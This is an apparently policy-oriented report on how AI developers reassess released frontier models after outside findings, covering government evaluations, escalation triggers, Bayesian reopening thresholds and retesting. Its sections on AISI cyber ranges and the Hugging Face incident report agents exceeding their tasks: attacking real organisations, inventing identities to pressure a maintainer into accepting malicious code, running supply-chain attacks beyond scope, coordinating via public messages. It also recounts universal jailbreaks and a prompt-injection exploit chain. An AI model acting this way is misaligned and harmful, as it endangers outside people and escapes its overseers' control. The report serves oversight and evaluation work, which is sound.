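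The last session took place on 22 August 2025, and the paper came out on 18 February 2026. Participants mostly used models such as OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, and GPT-5 was available only for about the last two weeks. By publication, the companies had released newer models. A developer can fairly cite the trial when reassessing its findings on the models tested, but cannot use it to clear a model released a year later. It would have to run the trial again for the newer model, which takes months, and the next model may be out before the results are.

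The paper is still valuable to assessors because it measures the alternative directly, which threat-intelligence reports almost never do. It also shows how far a high score on a written biology test can be from success in the lab. One of the two funders was the Frontier Model Forum, whose members sell the models in question. The team consulted the funders on the design, but they had no authority over it. The team also registered its main measure in advance, which makes it harder to slant the result afterwards.

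### What the UK institute found in 2026

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before and after release. Developers give it versions with some safeguards switched off, which few academics can get. In April 2026, its experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that outside testers had confirmed the fix. But AISI could not properly test the final version before launch, so it could not confirm the fix itself.

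Six hours is roughly consistent with AISI's earlier work. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reports that the institute's testers used to need only minutes to find a universal jailbreak, but by late 2025 needed several hours. They had found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested.

AISI's next result came by accident, from a comparison of two cyber ranges in late July. Cyber ranges are simulated networks in which an agent practises an attack, and AISI ran seven models through them 122 times in total. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes ten runs in which agents went beyond the test and acted against real people and organisations on the open internet. In the worst case, an agent tried to plant malicious code in a public software project and invented identities to press a maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI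 found no resulting real-world harm, and disclosed the incident on 4 August, as Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The runs were not independent, which makes the difference between 9 in 43 and 1 in 35 harder to interpret. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for using its accounts. Later agents found and used them, so a single run that went wrong may have led to others.

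The test conditions matter as much as the counts. AISI had allowed internet access and turned off the classifiers, as it normally did for cyber tests. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe it could succeed only by going outside the task. AISI had not told the agents to stay off the internet or to avoid deceiving people. It also could not tell when an agent knew its actions were real. Even so, some agents behaved this way when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended.

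This is mainly evidence about the models' propensities and secondarily about their skill. A developer expecting a finding about cyber capability would probably not know where to put it. It belongs in the threat model for an agent that causes harm while pursuing an assigned goal. AISI describes in full the changes to its own work: tighter network controls, live monitoring and checks that each task can be solved by the intended route. It says it is continuing to investigate with Anthropic and OpenAI, but doesn't mention a reassessment of either model.

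AISI built a simulation based on the incident and tested GPT-6 Astra in it before release, again without the cyber classifiers. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack, an attack on other people's software through the code it depends on, in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its own, and GPT-5.5 never did. Astra still carried out such attacks occasionally when AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the local parts of the environment were in scope. Astra often asked for permission first. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated that as approval.

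OpenAI's own test of whether models exceed their scope had ranked the two models in the opposite order, with Sol at 48% and Astra at zero. The tests used different situations, so both results may be right, but anyone who had seen only OpenAI's result would have thought the problem had been solved in Astra.

The main doubt about AISI's figures is whether Astra noticed that its surroundings were simulated and behaved differently as a result. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of control over AI, similarly said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to ensure that evaluation results are informative about any setting other than the one tested. AISI thought it possible that Astra would attempt such an attack outside a simulation.

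OpenAI had the result before it released the model on 3 September. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a post by the software security company Socket, points out that OpenAI described the attacks in the system card but left them out of the launch announcement. AISI did not publish its own post until 28 September, so for almost four weeks a customer who read only the announcement would not have known about the attacks. OpenAI released Astra with classifiers that should block this behaviour.

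### The test of December 2026

AISI has since tested Astra again, this time as a released model. On 1 December it published results from Zero Energy, its hardest range so far, which imitates the well-protected network of a research company. AISI planted no route for the attacker to find. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

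*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra typically needed 42.6 hours and $429 for a success, and GPT-6.2 Astra needed 15.4 hours and $168. The models received only a goal and built or repaired their own tools.

AISI's result bears directly on OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model meets that threshold if, among other things, it can devise and carry out new attack strategies against hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. OpenAI had already declared Astra Critical in September, so the result supports that finding. If OpenAI had left Astra at High, the result would have been a very strong reason to reassess it.

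But the range was easier than its description suggests. A misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal services from the start, though they still had no login details. Automated protection was running, but nobody was watching the network or responding to the attack. AISI had also turned off one of Windows' stronger defences for technical reasons, and the models' safeguards were off. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. He also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones.

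An earlier outside test of Astra had a different result. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that evaluates models' cyber abilities, found that the model could consistently exploit serious vulnerabilities but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. The two results do not contradict each other, because each tester decides what "hardened" means. This is why a developer should record the exact target when it records a model's failure.

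### American government tests

The UK institute's American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow it to test their models before and after release. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, often of models with reduced safeguards or none. CAISI can also test in classified settings, which may suit weapons research but makes the results harder for outsiders to use.

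OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT agent, which was already on sale. CAISI at first thought that nobody could exploit them, but on further analysis it combined them with an attack on the AI itself and succeeded about half the time. An attacker could then have controlled the computer the agent was using and impersonated its user on other websites. OpenAI was right to treat the flaws as problems to repair, because they exposed users to attackers and did not reveal a new ability in the model. CAISI's mistaken first judgement is a good reason not to close a report on the day it arrives.

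CAISI's findings about American models are harder to find. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that in June 2026 the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments. The ban can't have been complete or permanent, since NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July. That assessment compared how well Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and other models could turn a known vulnerability into a working attack. CAISI assessed two more Chinese models in 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro and, according to NIST's list, GLM-5.2. Both have open weights, so their makers cannot add a safeguard to copies people have already downloaded.

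These assessments matter to American developers because they help measure what attackers can get elsewhere. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* gives the overall gap as of April 2026. If the gap holds, a dangerous ability that first appears in a closed American model could be available without safeguards less than a year later. But the figure is an average across several fields, so the gap in cyberattacks or biology may be quite different.

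CAISI also seems to have less influence than its British counterpart, AISI. According to Transformer, AISI has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. The system cards for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none from CAISI. CAISI appears to have tested Fable days before the government forced the model offline, but its results had little effect on the decision.

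### How often developers respond in public

In the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, Stephen Casper and colleagues tried to count the responses to outside findings. They collected 1,120 findings about frontier models from 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations. They classed 211 as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that could pose a credible hazard under the developers' own frameworks, and 179 of these met their criteria for significant risk.

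Casper and colleagues found no specific and proportionate public response from the company for 154 of the 179 findings (86%). A response counted only if the company documented a particular measure, such as a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly linked it to the finding. They found some uptake in government policy for 40 of the 211 findings, and binding action in only one case.

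The 86% is a fair measure of how little outsiders can verify, but it is not the share of findings that companies ignored. A company may have fixed a flaw quietly or applied the lesson to its next model without naming the source, and nobody outside can tell a quiet repair from no repair. Companies also have a decent reason to keep some details private, because a precise account of a repair can help an attacker look for remaining weaknesses.

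*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces 519 evaluations that companies chose to cite in 75 system cards and classes 68% of them as the developers' own. Some outside evaluators receive money from the companies they assess. An evaluator that depends on a developer for both access and income has reason to hesitate before pressing it for an answer.

Developers could make their responses to significant outside findings much easier to check by adding one line to the system card for each finding. The line would give the date, who found the problem, what the company changed and whether it reassessed its earlier conclusion about the model's capabilities. None of these details would help an attacker. For the Fable 5 jailbreak, the last item could have noted that staff gave the same tasks to weaker models, which also completed them.

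## Deciding whether a signal reopens the assessment

The developer of a popular model receives far more reports than it could answer with a full round of testing, so someone has to decide which ones justify reopening the release assessment. OpenAI's incident plan sorts safety incidents by severity, but reports that bear on a capability finding need to be sorted differently, because a harmless demonstration can contradict the finding while a severe incident may be consistent with it.

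### Six steps from report to decision

In this invented example, a developer releases a model in January after judging it below the threshold for cyberattacks. In March, a university team reports that the model took over a well-defended practice network without human help in six of ten attempts, using software the team had built around it.

Staff first verify the report. They ask the team for its software and full transcripts, repeat the attack and succeed in three of ten attempts. That is fewer than the team reported, but the developer's own testers had never succeeded, so the report is broadly true. When staff can't repeat an attack, which is more likely if criminals carried it out, they need confirmation from the victim or whoever investigated the break-in. If they can't get it, they should mark the report as unconfirmed rather than false and set a date to review it.

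Next they identify the model version and the conditions, including tools, settings and any human help. The team used the January version through a research account with the cyber refusals switched off. It had also left one server without a recent security update, which made the network somewhat easier to attack than the report suggested. This weakens the evidence but doesn't invalidate it.

Staff then look for the claim in the release assessment that the report contradicts. The assessment stated that the model could not take over a hardened network unaided, and cited 20 failed attempts. The report contradicts the assumption that the testers had got close to the most the model could do, not the test results themselves. Many outside reports about capability will also contradict an assumption rather than a result, so a developer that records its test scores but not the assumptions behind them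 will struggle to say what a new report puts in doubt. If the report contradicts no claim, it may be irrelevant, or the release assessment may have overlooked a danger. An overlooked danger is worse than a mistaken score because no earlier test bears on it.

The contradicted claim usually tells staff what kind of doubt they face. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, separates safety cases based on inability, where the model lacks the dangerous capability, from those based on control, where safeguards contain a capability the model has. Adding the threat model gives three possibilities:

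| Claim in the release assessment | Report that would contradict it | What is in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The model cannot do this, even without safeguards | An outside team gets the model to do it | The capability finding |
| Attackers cannot get this past the safeguards without great effort | A simple jailbreak works across many questions | The safeguards |
| Severe harm could come only from these actors, by these routes | An agent attacks outsiders while doing an ordinary task | The threat model |

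In the example the capability finding is in doubt. The report is no evidence about the safeguards, because the team had them switched off.

The fifth step is to look for related reports in the developer's logs, other companies' warnings and published research. Staff find a news article and two blog posts about the university's result. None of the writers tested the model, so the developer still has only one piece of evidence.

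Finally, the person responsible decides whether to reopen the assessment, records the reasons and names who can hear an appeal. The record should include the evidence on both sides and what further result would change the decision.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes a format that would suit this record. The decision-maker claims to understand the matter well enough to decide, and supports the claim by showing that they can explain the safety argument, reason with it, predict from it, challenge it and revise it. They also list what they do not understand and say whether it matters. This is useful because an AI system can now draft a coherent memo about a report that nobody at the company has understood. The paper works through the format for a fictional robotics company and describes tests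 of a decision-maker's understanding, but nobody has taken the tests yet, so it is unknown whether they would catch a manager who signed the memo without understanding the report.

The person who sent the report and any employee who worked on it should be able to appeal the decision. The appeal should go to someone who did not make the first decision and is not responsible for the model's sales. An outside researcher also needs a named contact and a date by which to expect an answer.

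### How far one report should move the estimate

On release day, the developer in the example thought there was a 5% chance that the model was really above the threshold. Bayes' rule gives the new probability after a report. In terms of odds,

new odds = old odds × *P*(report if above) / *P*(report if below).

A probability of 5% is odds of 5 to 95. Suppose a report this good would have a 50% chance of arriving if the model were above the threshold. If the model were below, the chance would be 5%, because outsiders sometimes misconfigure a network or misread a log. The report is ten times more likely if the model is above the threshold than if it is below, so the odds become 50 to 95, which is a probability of 34%. If the team had posted only a video of the attack, that evidence might have been just twice as likely if the model were above, and the probability would have risen to 10%.

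Whether 34% is high enough depends on the burden of a reassessment, *C*, and the harm from missing the danger, *L*. If *p* is the probability that the model is above the threshold, the developer should reopen the assessment when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, which is the same as *p* being greater than *C*/*L*. If *L* is five times *C*, the developer should reopen it when *p* is above 20%.

| Evidence received | Probability that the model is above the threshold | Reopen at 20%? |
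|---|---|---|
| Nothing since release | 5% | No |
| One weak report (twice as likely if above) | 10% | No |
| Two independent weak reports | 17% | No |
| Three independent weak reports | 30% | Yes |
| One strong report (ten times as likely if above) | 34% | Yes |
| Monitoring that would notice misuse 30% of the time finds none | 3.6% | No |

Several weak reports are stronger evidence than one only if they are independent. Three people repeating the same story count as one report, and three teams that used the same faulty test may all have made the same mistake.

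The last row shows that a quarter with no findings is only weak evidence that the model is below the threshold. If the model is above it, the monitoring still has a 70% chance of finding nothing, so the probability that the model is above the threshold falls only from 5% to 0.035/(0.035 + 0.95), or 3.6%. A second quarter with no findings is even weaker evidence if the monitoring has the same blind spots.

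The 20% line holds only if a reassessment would certainly discover the danger and prevent the loss. If the new tests had only an even chance of discovering it, the line would rise to 40%, and the strong report would no longer justify them. The line also depends on the loss being five times the cost of a reassessment, and the harm that frontier frameworks are meant to prevent could be far greater. If the loss were 50 times the cost, the line would fall to 2%, and the developer should have tested more before release, when its own estimate was already 5%.

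Nobody can measure these probabilities precisely. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) found it difficult to quantify their confidence in even a fragment of a cyber safety case. The fragment had seven parts that all had to hold, so 95% confidence in the whole required 99.3% confidence in each part (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95). If a new report lowered confidence in one part to 90%, confidence in the whole would fall to 86%. They also had language models play the experts in a Delphi exercise, a structured way to collect and combine expert estimates. This makes the estimates easier to reproduce, but not necessarily more accurate.

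The calculation is still useful with rough numbers because it makes assessors state where they disagree. One may think a safe model would rarely be the subject of a good report, while another has seen dozens of faulty ones. They can check this against past reports, which is easier than arguing over whether the latest one is "concerning".

### False alarms and missed signals

Even under a good rule, most reopened assessments may turn out to have been right. If 20 of 400 capability findings like the one in the example are wrong, then at the rates assumed above, ten of the wrong findings and 19 of the 380 correct ones attract a strong report. The developers reopen 29 assessments and overturn ten. If each reassessment counts as a loss of one unit and each missed dangerous model as a loss of five, the reassessments lose 29 units and prevent a loss of 50. They are therefore worth doing, although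 a manager who sees 19 apparently wasted reassessments may want a stricter rule.

No strong report comes in about the other ten wrong findings, so only weaker reports or routine retesting can expose them. Reports that fall below the threshold for reopening the assessment are therefore worth keeping. A report that raises the estimate to 10% may well justify a day's work, even if it doesn't justify weeks of testing. Anthropic ran a small check of this kind when it gave weaker models the tasks from the Fable 5 jailbreak.

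Staff also need a default response to reports they can neither confirm nor dismiss. OpenAI has one for internal training and evaluations, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). If an alert suggests that a model has violated a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity.

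Thirty minutes would be unworkable for a public product, because reproducing a report can take days and a pause affects every customer. A developer could keep the same default but give staff ten working days to show that a serious report is false or irrelevant. If they haven't done so by then, they would reopen the assessment while the model stays on sale.

### Listing in advance what would defeat the safety case

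Staff can find which claim a signal contradicts much faster if the developer wrote down on release day what would contradict each claim. A good safety case has a place for this in its list of important defeaters, which are reasons to doubt that the evidence supports a claim.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works through an argument that a model lacks dangerous cyber abilities. It breaks down the claim that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk into particular ways of causing harm, such as helping a technical non-expert attack critical infrastructure. For each one, it sets test tasks and a score that the model must not reach. In the paper's example, the claim fails if the model raises a non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice.

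Goemans and colleagues list several things that could undermine the argument. Commercial pressure may lead testers to choose tasks the model does badly. Attackers may keep their best elicitation methods secret, and a state may have private data on software flaws that would make fine-tuning more effective. Goemans and colleagues suggest setting thresholds conservatively, so that an improvement in the model's performance after release does not immediately mean it has become dangerous.

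These doubts are too general to use as triggers, because staff would not know when one had come true. A developer can restate each doubt as something observable. For secret elicitation methods, the trigger could be any outside team reaching the apprentice score on the developer's own tasks, whatever software it uses.

Goemans and colleagues also want the safety case to include a protocol for revising it and another for taking the model offline quickly if the argument fails. No list can cover attacks that nobody has imagined, so they rely on monitoring for those. They concede that the harm may happen before anyone can respond.

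If a model's safety depends on its safeguards, the condition that defeats the safety case can be a numerical limit. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes red-teamers who keep attacking the safeguards after release. A mathematical model converts the time they need to get harmful requests answered into an estimate of how much the assistant adds to the expected harm from novices. The developer promises to act before the estimate passes a fixed limit, by strengthening the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricting access.

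Repairs take time, so the developer has to forecast risk as well as estimate its current level. Clymer and colleagues allow one month for repairs and require the risk forecast for a month ahead to stay under the limit. If the risk could double in that month, the developer must act when the current risk reaches half the limit. The one-month figure is arbitrary, and a real developer would replace it with its own. Some of the inputs are surveyed expert opinions, so the result is only approximate.

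Safety cases come from industries such as aerospace and nuclear power, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, 2026) draws on methods from those industries to rethink how AI developers write them. In September 2026, OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it is difficult to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation. Signatories of the EU Code must already state the conditions under which their justification for a released model would fail.

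### Fixed triggers, pattern triggers and expert judgement

Makers of self-driving vehicles already use fixed triggers. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires safety performance indicators, each of which links a claim in the safety case to a measured quantity with a limit. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, point out that the claim is false if the quantity passes the limit, but may also be false if it doesn't. A developer therefore can't conclude that its assessment still holds just because no trigger has been reached.

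The standard requires makers to use leading indicators, such as how often a vehicle's fail-safe activates unexpectedly, as well as lagging indicators, which record harm that has already happened. For an AI model, a leading indicator could be the time red-teamers need to find a jailbreak. If that time drops from 40 hours to four, the developer has a reason to reopen its review of the safeguards before anyone is hurt.

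Ratiu and colleagues suggest monitoring the indicators themselves. If a serious loss occurs and none of the lower-level indicators has passed its limit, the set is incomplete. AI developers could likewise review their triggers after any incident that met none of them.

Fixed triggers are quick to apply, and outsiders can check whether the developer followed them, but some depend on someone first noticing a change. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises a commitment to reassess a model after a material gain in capability, because the gain may already be too large for the mitigations by the time anyone notices it. Reassessing on fixed dates avoids this problem. Google may test more often if the rate of progress suggests that its safety buffer is too small, but this also depends on someone noticing.

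A pattern trigger reopens the assessment when several weak reports together provide enough evidence. In the example, three independent weak reports raised the estimate almost as much as one strong report, so the developer could set the trigger in advance at three such reports against the same claim within 90 days. Staff would have to file reports by the claim they contradict. Otherwise, the safeguards team may handle a jailbreak in January and the research team a paper in March, and nobody will notice that both cast doubt on the same assumption.

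Experts are needed to judge cases the rules did not foresee and to decide whether reports are independent. But they may disagree about the same report, and a busy expert can easily find a reason to wait. Developers could combine rules with expert judgement by letting experts reopen an assessment without a trigger, but requiring a written reason, open to appeal, for leaving one closed after a trigger.

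### The stress test of April 2026

Written triggers may look sensible but still miss the incidents they are meant to catch. To test this, *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) develops eight criteria and applies them to ten incidents. An assessor can escalate an incident, issue an alert or discard the case. The criteria are meant for deciding whether an incident needs an international response, so the results don't carry over directly to a developer's own assessment.

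The assessor first asks whether AI was a cause and whether the incident is in scope. Three kinds of event then lead to immediate escalation, even without confirmed harm: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of model weights, and a developer's loss of control over its model. The World Health Organization similarly requires countries to report any occurrence of smallpox.

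The next trigger is a pattern of incidents. If several incidents within a set period share a root cause, the assessor judges them together, as EU rules require for computer failures at financial firms. The remaining criteria cover the type and severity of the harm, its spread across borders, whether it can be reversed, and near misses.

Five of the ten incidents led to escalation, two to an alert and three to a discard. The GTG-1002 espionage campaign triggered immediate escalation, although it does not obviously fit any of the three listed events. The pattern trigger decided the outcome for sexual deepfakes made with the chatbot Grok. Users produced about 6,700 images an hour at the peak, but a single image would not have counted as severe.

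Two of the discarded cases show why a developer needs different criteria. In one, Indian authorities disrupted an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, but nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. A developer should search its logs before discarding such a case, because it may be the only party that can find out. In the other, OpenAI allegedly did not alert the authorities after its systems flagged violent conversations by a user who later carried out a school shooting. The case was discarded because AI did not cause the attack. But in OpenAI's own assessment, it would raise doubts about how well the company acts on its monitoring, which is one of its safeguards.

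Gomez and colleagues attribute the difficulty of the hardest cases to gaps in definitions and data. Severity scales don't account well for psychological distress or loss of dignity. Neither the deepfakes nor a case about chatbots' effects on users' mental health reached level 4 of 5 in any category of the quantified scale, and the scale has no way to combine categories. Escalation on grounds of severity requires level 4, but both cases still led to escalation on those grounds, so the assessors seem to have relied partly on their own judgement.

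Some legal definitions are just as hard to apply. For example, a developer can't tell from its logs whether an event infringed duties that protect fundamental rights. The EU's rules for financial firms instead use measurable thresholds, such as whether an incident affected more than 100,000 clients or lasted more than 24 hours.

Data is missing because the people who see a model's output often can't see the harm. A developer may see its model help with a weapon but never learn what the user did next, and the police who find the weapon have not seen the chat. Sharing data between developers only partly solves this. For example, intelligence services, journalists and media auditors uncovered the Russian influence campaigns among the ten incidents, and the developers' combined logs would not have revealed the pattern.

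Triggers built for separate events also work badly for ongoing harms. Gomez and colleagues propose measuring the normal rate of such a harm and escalating when it changes abnormally. This method would suit jailbreaks too. If a developer usually receives 50 jailbreak reports a month, a month with 150 should prompt a review, even if each report is minor. The developer would need enough past data to know what is normal, and few companies have published such data.

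The study is a useful but small first test. The team chose its ten incidents to cover the main areas of risk and included no routine complaints, so the results don't show how often the criteria would raise a false alarm. The same people wrote and applied the criteria, and they acknowledge that other assessors might decide some cases differently.

### When the developer judges its own model

The company that decides whether to reopen an assessment usually also earns money from the model. Gomez and colleagues observe that developers are nearly always the first to see a hazard and have the least incentive to report it, which they regard as an argument for mandatory reporting. Goemans and colleagues list developers' strong incentives against shutting down a model as a defeater in their template.

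This conflict can affect the result even when everyone is honest. In the earlier example, a developer that had started from 1% instead of 5% would have reached only 9% after the strong report, and would have left the assessment closed. An assessor who dislikes the answer can also decide that faulty reports are common, or that a reassessment would be very expensive. Each of these choices may be defensible, and an outsider who sees only the decision cannot tell which one determined it.

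It helps to fix the starting probability, the costs and the triggers on release day, when nobody knows which report they will apply to. Barrett, Fox and colleagues also recommend using outside challengers whose job is to find flaws in the safety case. But outsiders have interests too. A researcher may want a discovery to look important, and an evaluator may hope for another contract. Outsiders also know less about the model than its developers do.

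These are good reasons to leave the first decision with the developer and have an outsider check it afterwards. The check should include a random sample of the reports the developer dismissed. If the developer reopens an assessment, the new tests will show whether it was right to do so, but a report it wrongly dismisses may never be reviewed again.

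## Running the assessment again and acting on the result

In the earlier example, a university team reported that a released model had taken over a practice network in six of ten attempts, while the developer's own 20 attempts had all failed. Suppose the developer now reopens its assessment. It has to save the evidence, decide whether to restrict the model in the meantime, repeat the attack, test more widely, bring in outsiders and act on the result.

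### Preserving the evidence

Investigators collect logs first because providers delete them on a schedule. Anthropic kept customer data for 30 days with Claude Fable 5 so that it could study jailbreaks, a policy it admitted had real drawbacks with customers. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes a newer plan to store the data in cloud infrastructure that the customer controls. Until that system is ready, eligible customers can use the model with no data retention. Customer-controlled storage is better for privacy, but an investigator may need the customer's help to get the logs.

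Staff also need the exact version of the model and the instructions, classifiers and tools in use at the time. Otherwise, a test in April may run on a different product from the one in the March report. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI moved the saved copies of the models involved from their original locations into restricted storage, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. This preserved the evidence and made it harder for anyone to run those models by mistake.

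Old test records are worth rereading too. Once its staff knew how to recognise the behaviour seen in the break-in, OpenAI searched millions of past runs for similar behaviour and found that some of it had become more common during training. In the university example, staff should reread the 20 failures before running any new tests, because a model that repeatedly got within one step of success is much more worrying than one that never found a way in.

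### Restricting access while the tests run

New tests can take weeks, so the developer needs an interim restriction that covers the ability in doubt and as little else as possible. In the example, the developer could suspend or supervise research accounts like the university team's and leave ordinary customers' access unchanged. If the report had described a jailbreak that anyone could use, the restriction would have to apply to everyone.

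How quickly to act depends on how bad the report is. The common standard for jailbreaks that Anthropic is drafting with other companies would score each one on four criteria:

- how far it takes the attacker beyond existing tools, including weaker models
- how many different offensive tasks it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily other people could find it

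Capability has its own score, so a narrow jailbreak with alarming output would still stand out, as long as nobody averages the four scores. For the most severe class, Anthropic proposes to start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms the severity.

Someone also has to have the authority to act at night. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), an early proposal for handling released models that turn out to be dangerous, describes a hypothetical model that starts hijacking its users' requests at one in the morning. Software cuts off all but a few essential users once customers mark more than 3% of answers as unsatisfactory. The head of the security team then shuts the model down while the chief executive is asleep, because the response plan allows it. The 3% is invented, but it is sensible to have software make the quick, partial cut and a named person on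 duty decide on a full shutdown.

### Repeating the attack and going beyond it

Staff first repeat the attack under the reported conditions, then change one thing at a time, such as installing the missing security update on the practice network, rewording the instructions or giving the model more hours. The model should get at least everything the university team gave it, since the next attacker can start from the team's published method. METR's template framework also calls for testers to check the transcripts for bugs and refusals that may have lowered the score.

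Testers should check that the tasks can be solved, because failing an impossible task doesn't show that a model lacks ability. Impossible tasks may also provoke misbehaviour. OpenAI's agents were taking a test called ExploitGym when they broke into Hugging Face. No model has solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and its creators believe that some may be impossible. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on their improvised message board. The longer the agents were allowed to work, the more likely they were to probe their surroundings, so a short test can miss bad behaviour as well as ability.

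The developer has to test the model without safeguards to check whether the capability finding was right, and with them to measure how much of the risk remains for customers. OpenAI did both after the break-in. It built an evaluation of how readily a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the tendency could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. This ratio is hard to interpret without the starting rate. For example, a hundredfold fall from 50% leaves 0.5%, or 5,000 cases in a million runs.

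OpenAI also replayed records of the incident through the system that reviews agents' actions in its products, and the system flagged many of the dangerous actions. A replay takes little effort but probably overstates how well the system would work in a live incident, because an agent that is stopped at its first attempt may try something the system doesn't recognise.

Anyone who tests the public version needs to know which model is answering. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to a weaker model and notifies the user. But Willison (2026) pointed out that other launch safeguards, aimed at people using Fable to build competing models, made its answers less effective without notifying the user. Anthropic expected these safeguards to affect about 0.03% of traffic. An outsider measuring how well Fable does AI research could trigger them and get a low score without knowing why.

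Staff can also give the same tasks to models they have already assessed, as Anthropic did with the Fable jailbreak. The Frontier Model Forum calls this a relative capability assessment. It is quick, but it carries over any mistake in the earlier assessment. If the developer wrongly cleared the older model, a model that is no worse could still be unsafe.

### How many attempts are enough

The developer saw no success in 20 attempts before release. If the attempts were independent, the model's true success rate could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. This upper limit is the value of *p* that satisfies (1 − *p*)²⁰ = 0.05, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14.

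Now suppose the true rate is 2%. The chance that all 20 attempts fail is 0.98²⁰, or 67%, so the developer will probably see no successes. Someone who tries 200 times has a 98% chance (1 − 0.98²⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. A report from the field can therefore be right even though the original test was sound. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, the developer would have needed 149 attempts (ln 0.05 / ln 0.98 ≈ 148.3, rounded up).

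| True success rate | Chance that 20 attempts all fail | Attempts needed for a 95% chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 29 |
| 5% | 36% | 59 |
| 2% | 67% | 149 |
| 1% | 82% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 98% | 2,995 |

The last column also gives the number of failures in a row the developer would need to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is below the one in the first column. This number is approximately three divided by that first-column rate.

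Whether a 2% success rate matters depends on how much each failure sets the attacker back. A hacker whose software can detect success may run hundreds of attempts overnight, so 2% is enough unless the target notices. Someone growing a pathogen may lose weeks with each failure. Testing can also be fairly cheap. A successful run by GPT-6 Astra on AISI's hardest cyber range typically cost $429, and 149 attempts at that price would cost about $64,000.

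Small samples don't explain the university's result, however. Even if the true rate with the developer's own set-up were 14%, the chance of six or more successes in ten attempts would be less than one in 1,000. The team's software almost certainly made the difference, along with the unpatched server. The developer would have learned very little from more attempts with the old set-up and needed a better one.

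The calculation also assumes that the attempts don't share a fault. If a broken tool ruined every run in the same way, 20 failures provide little more evidence than one. Testers should report the number of attempts and set it in advance, so that nobody can stop when the result looks good. A later report can fairly test the claim "No success in 20 attempts, so probably below 14%", but 20 attempts don't justify saying that the model cannot do the task.

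### Bringing in outside testers

The people who ran the first tests may find it hard to accept that they missed something, which is one reason to commission outsiders for the second round. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI (2026) brought in the security company CrowdStrike, among others, to check its account of what the models had done, and worked with METR and Redwood Research to assess the models' behaviour.

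The outside investigators depended on what OpenAI gave them. METR's *Hugging Face incident report* (2026) says they planned to spend two days on OpenAI's premises at the end of July. They returned twice in August, first to clarify how OpenAI had compiled the data and then because their second draft had noted gaps in the transcripts. OpenAI supplied a fuller set, which METR says made the report much stronger. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI had asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. A study of one week can explain an attack without showing whether anything similar happened in June. Outside testers should have a right to ask for more records and to say publicly if they don't get them.

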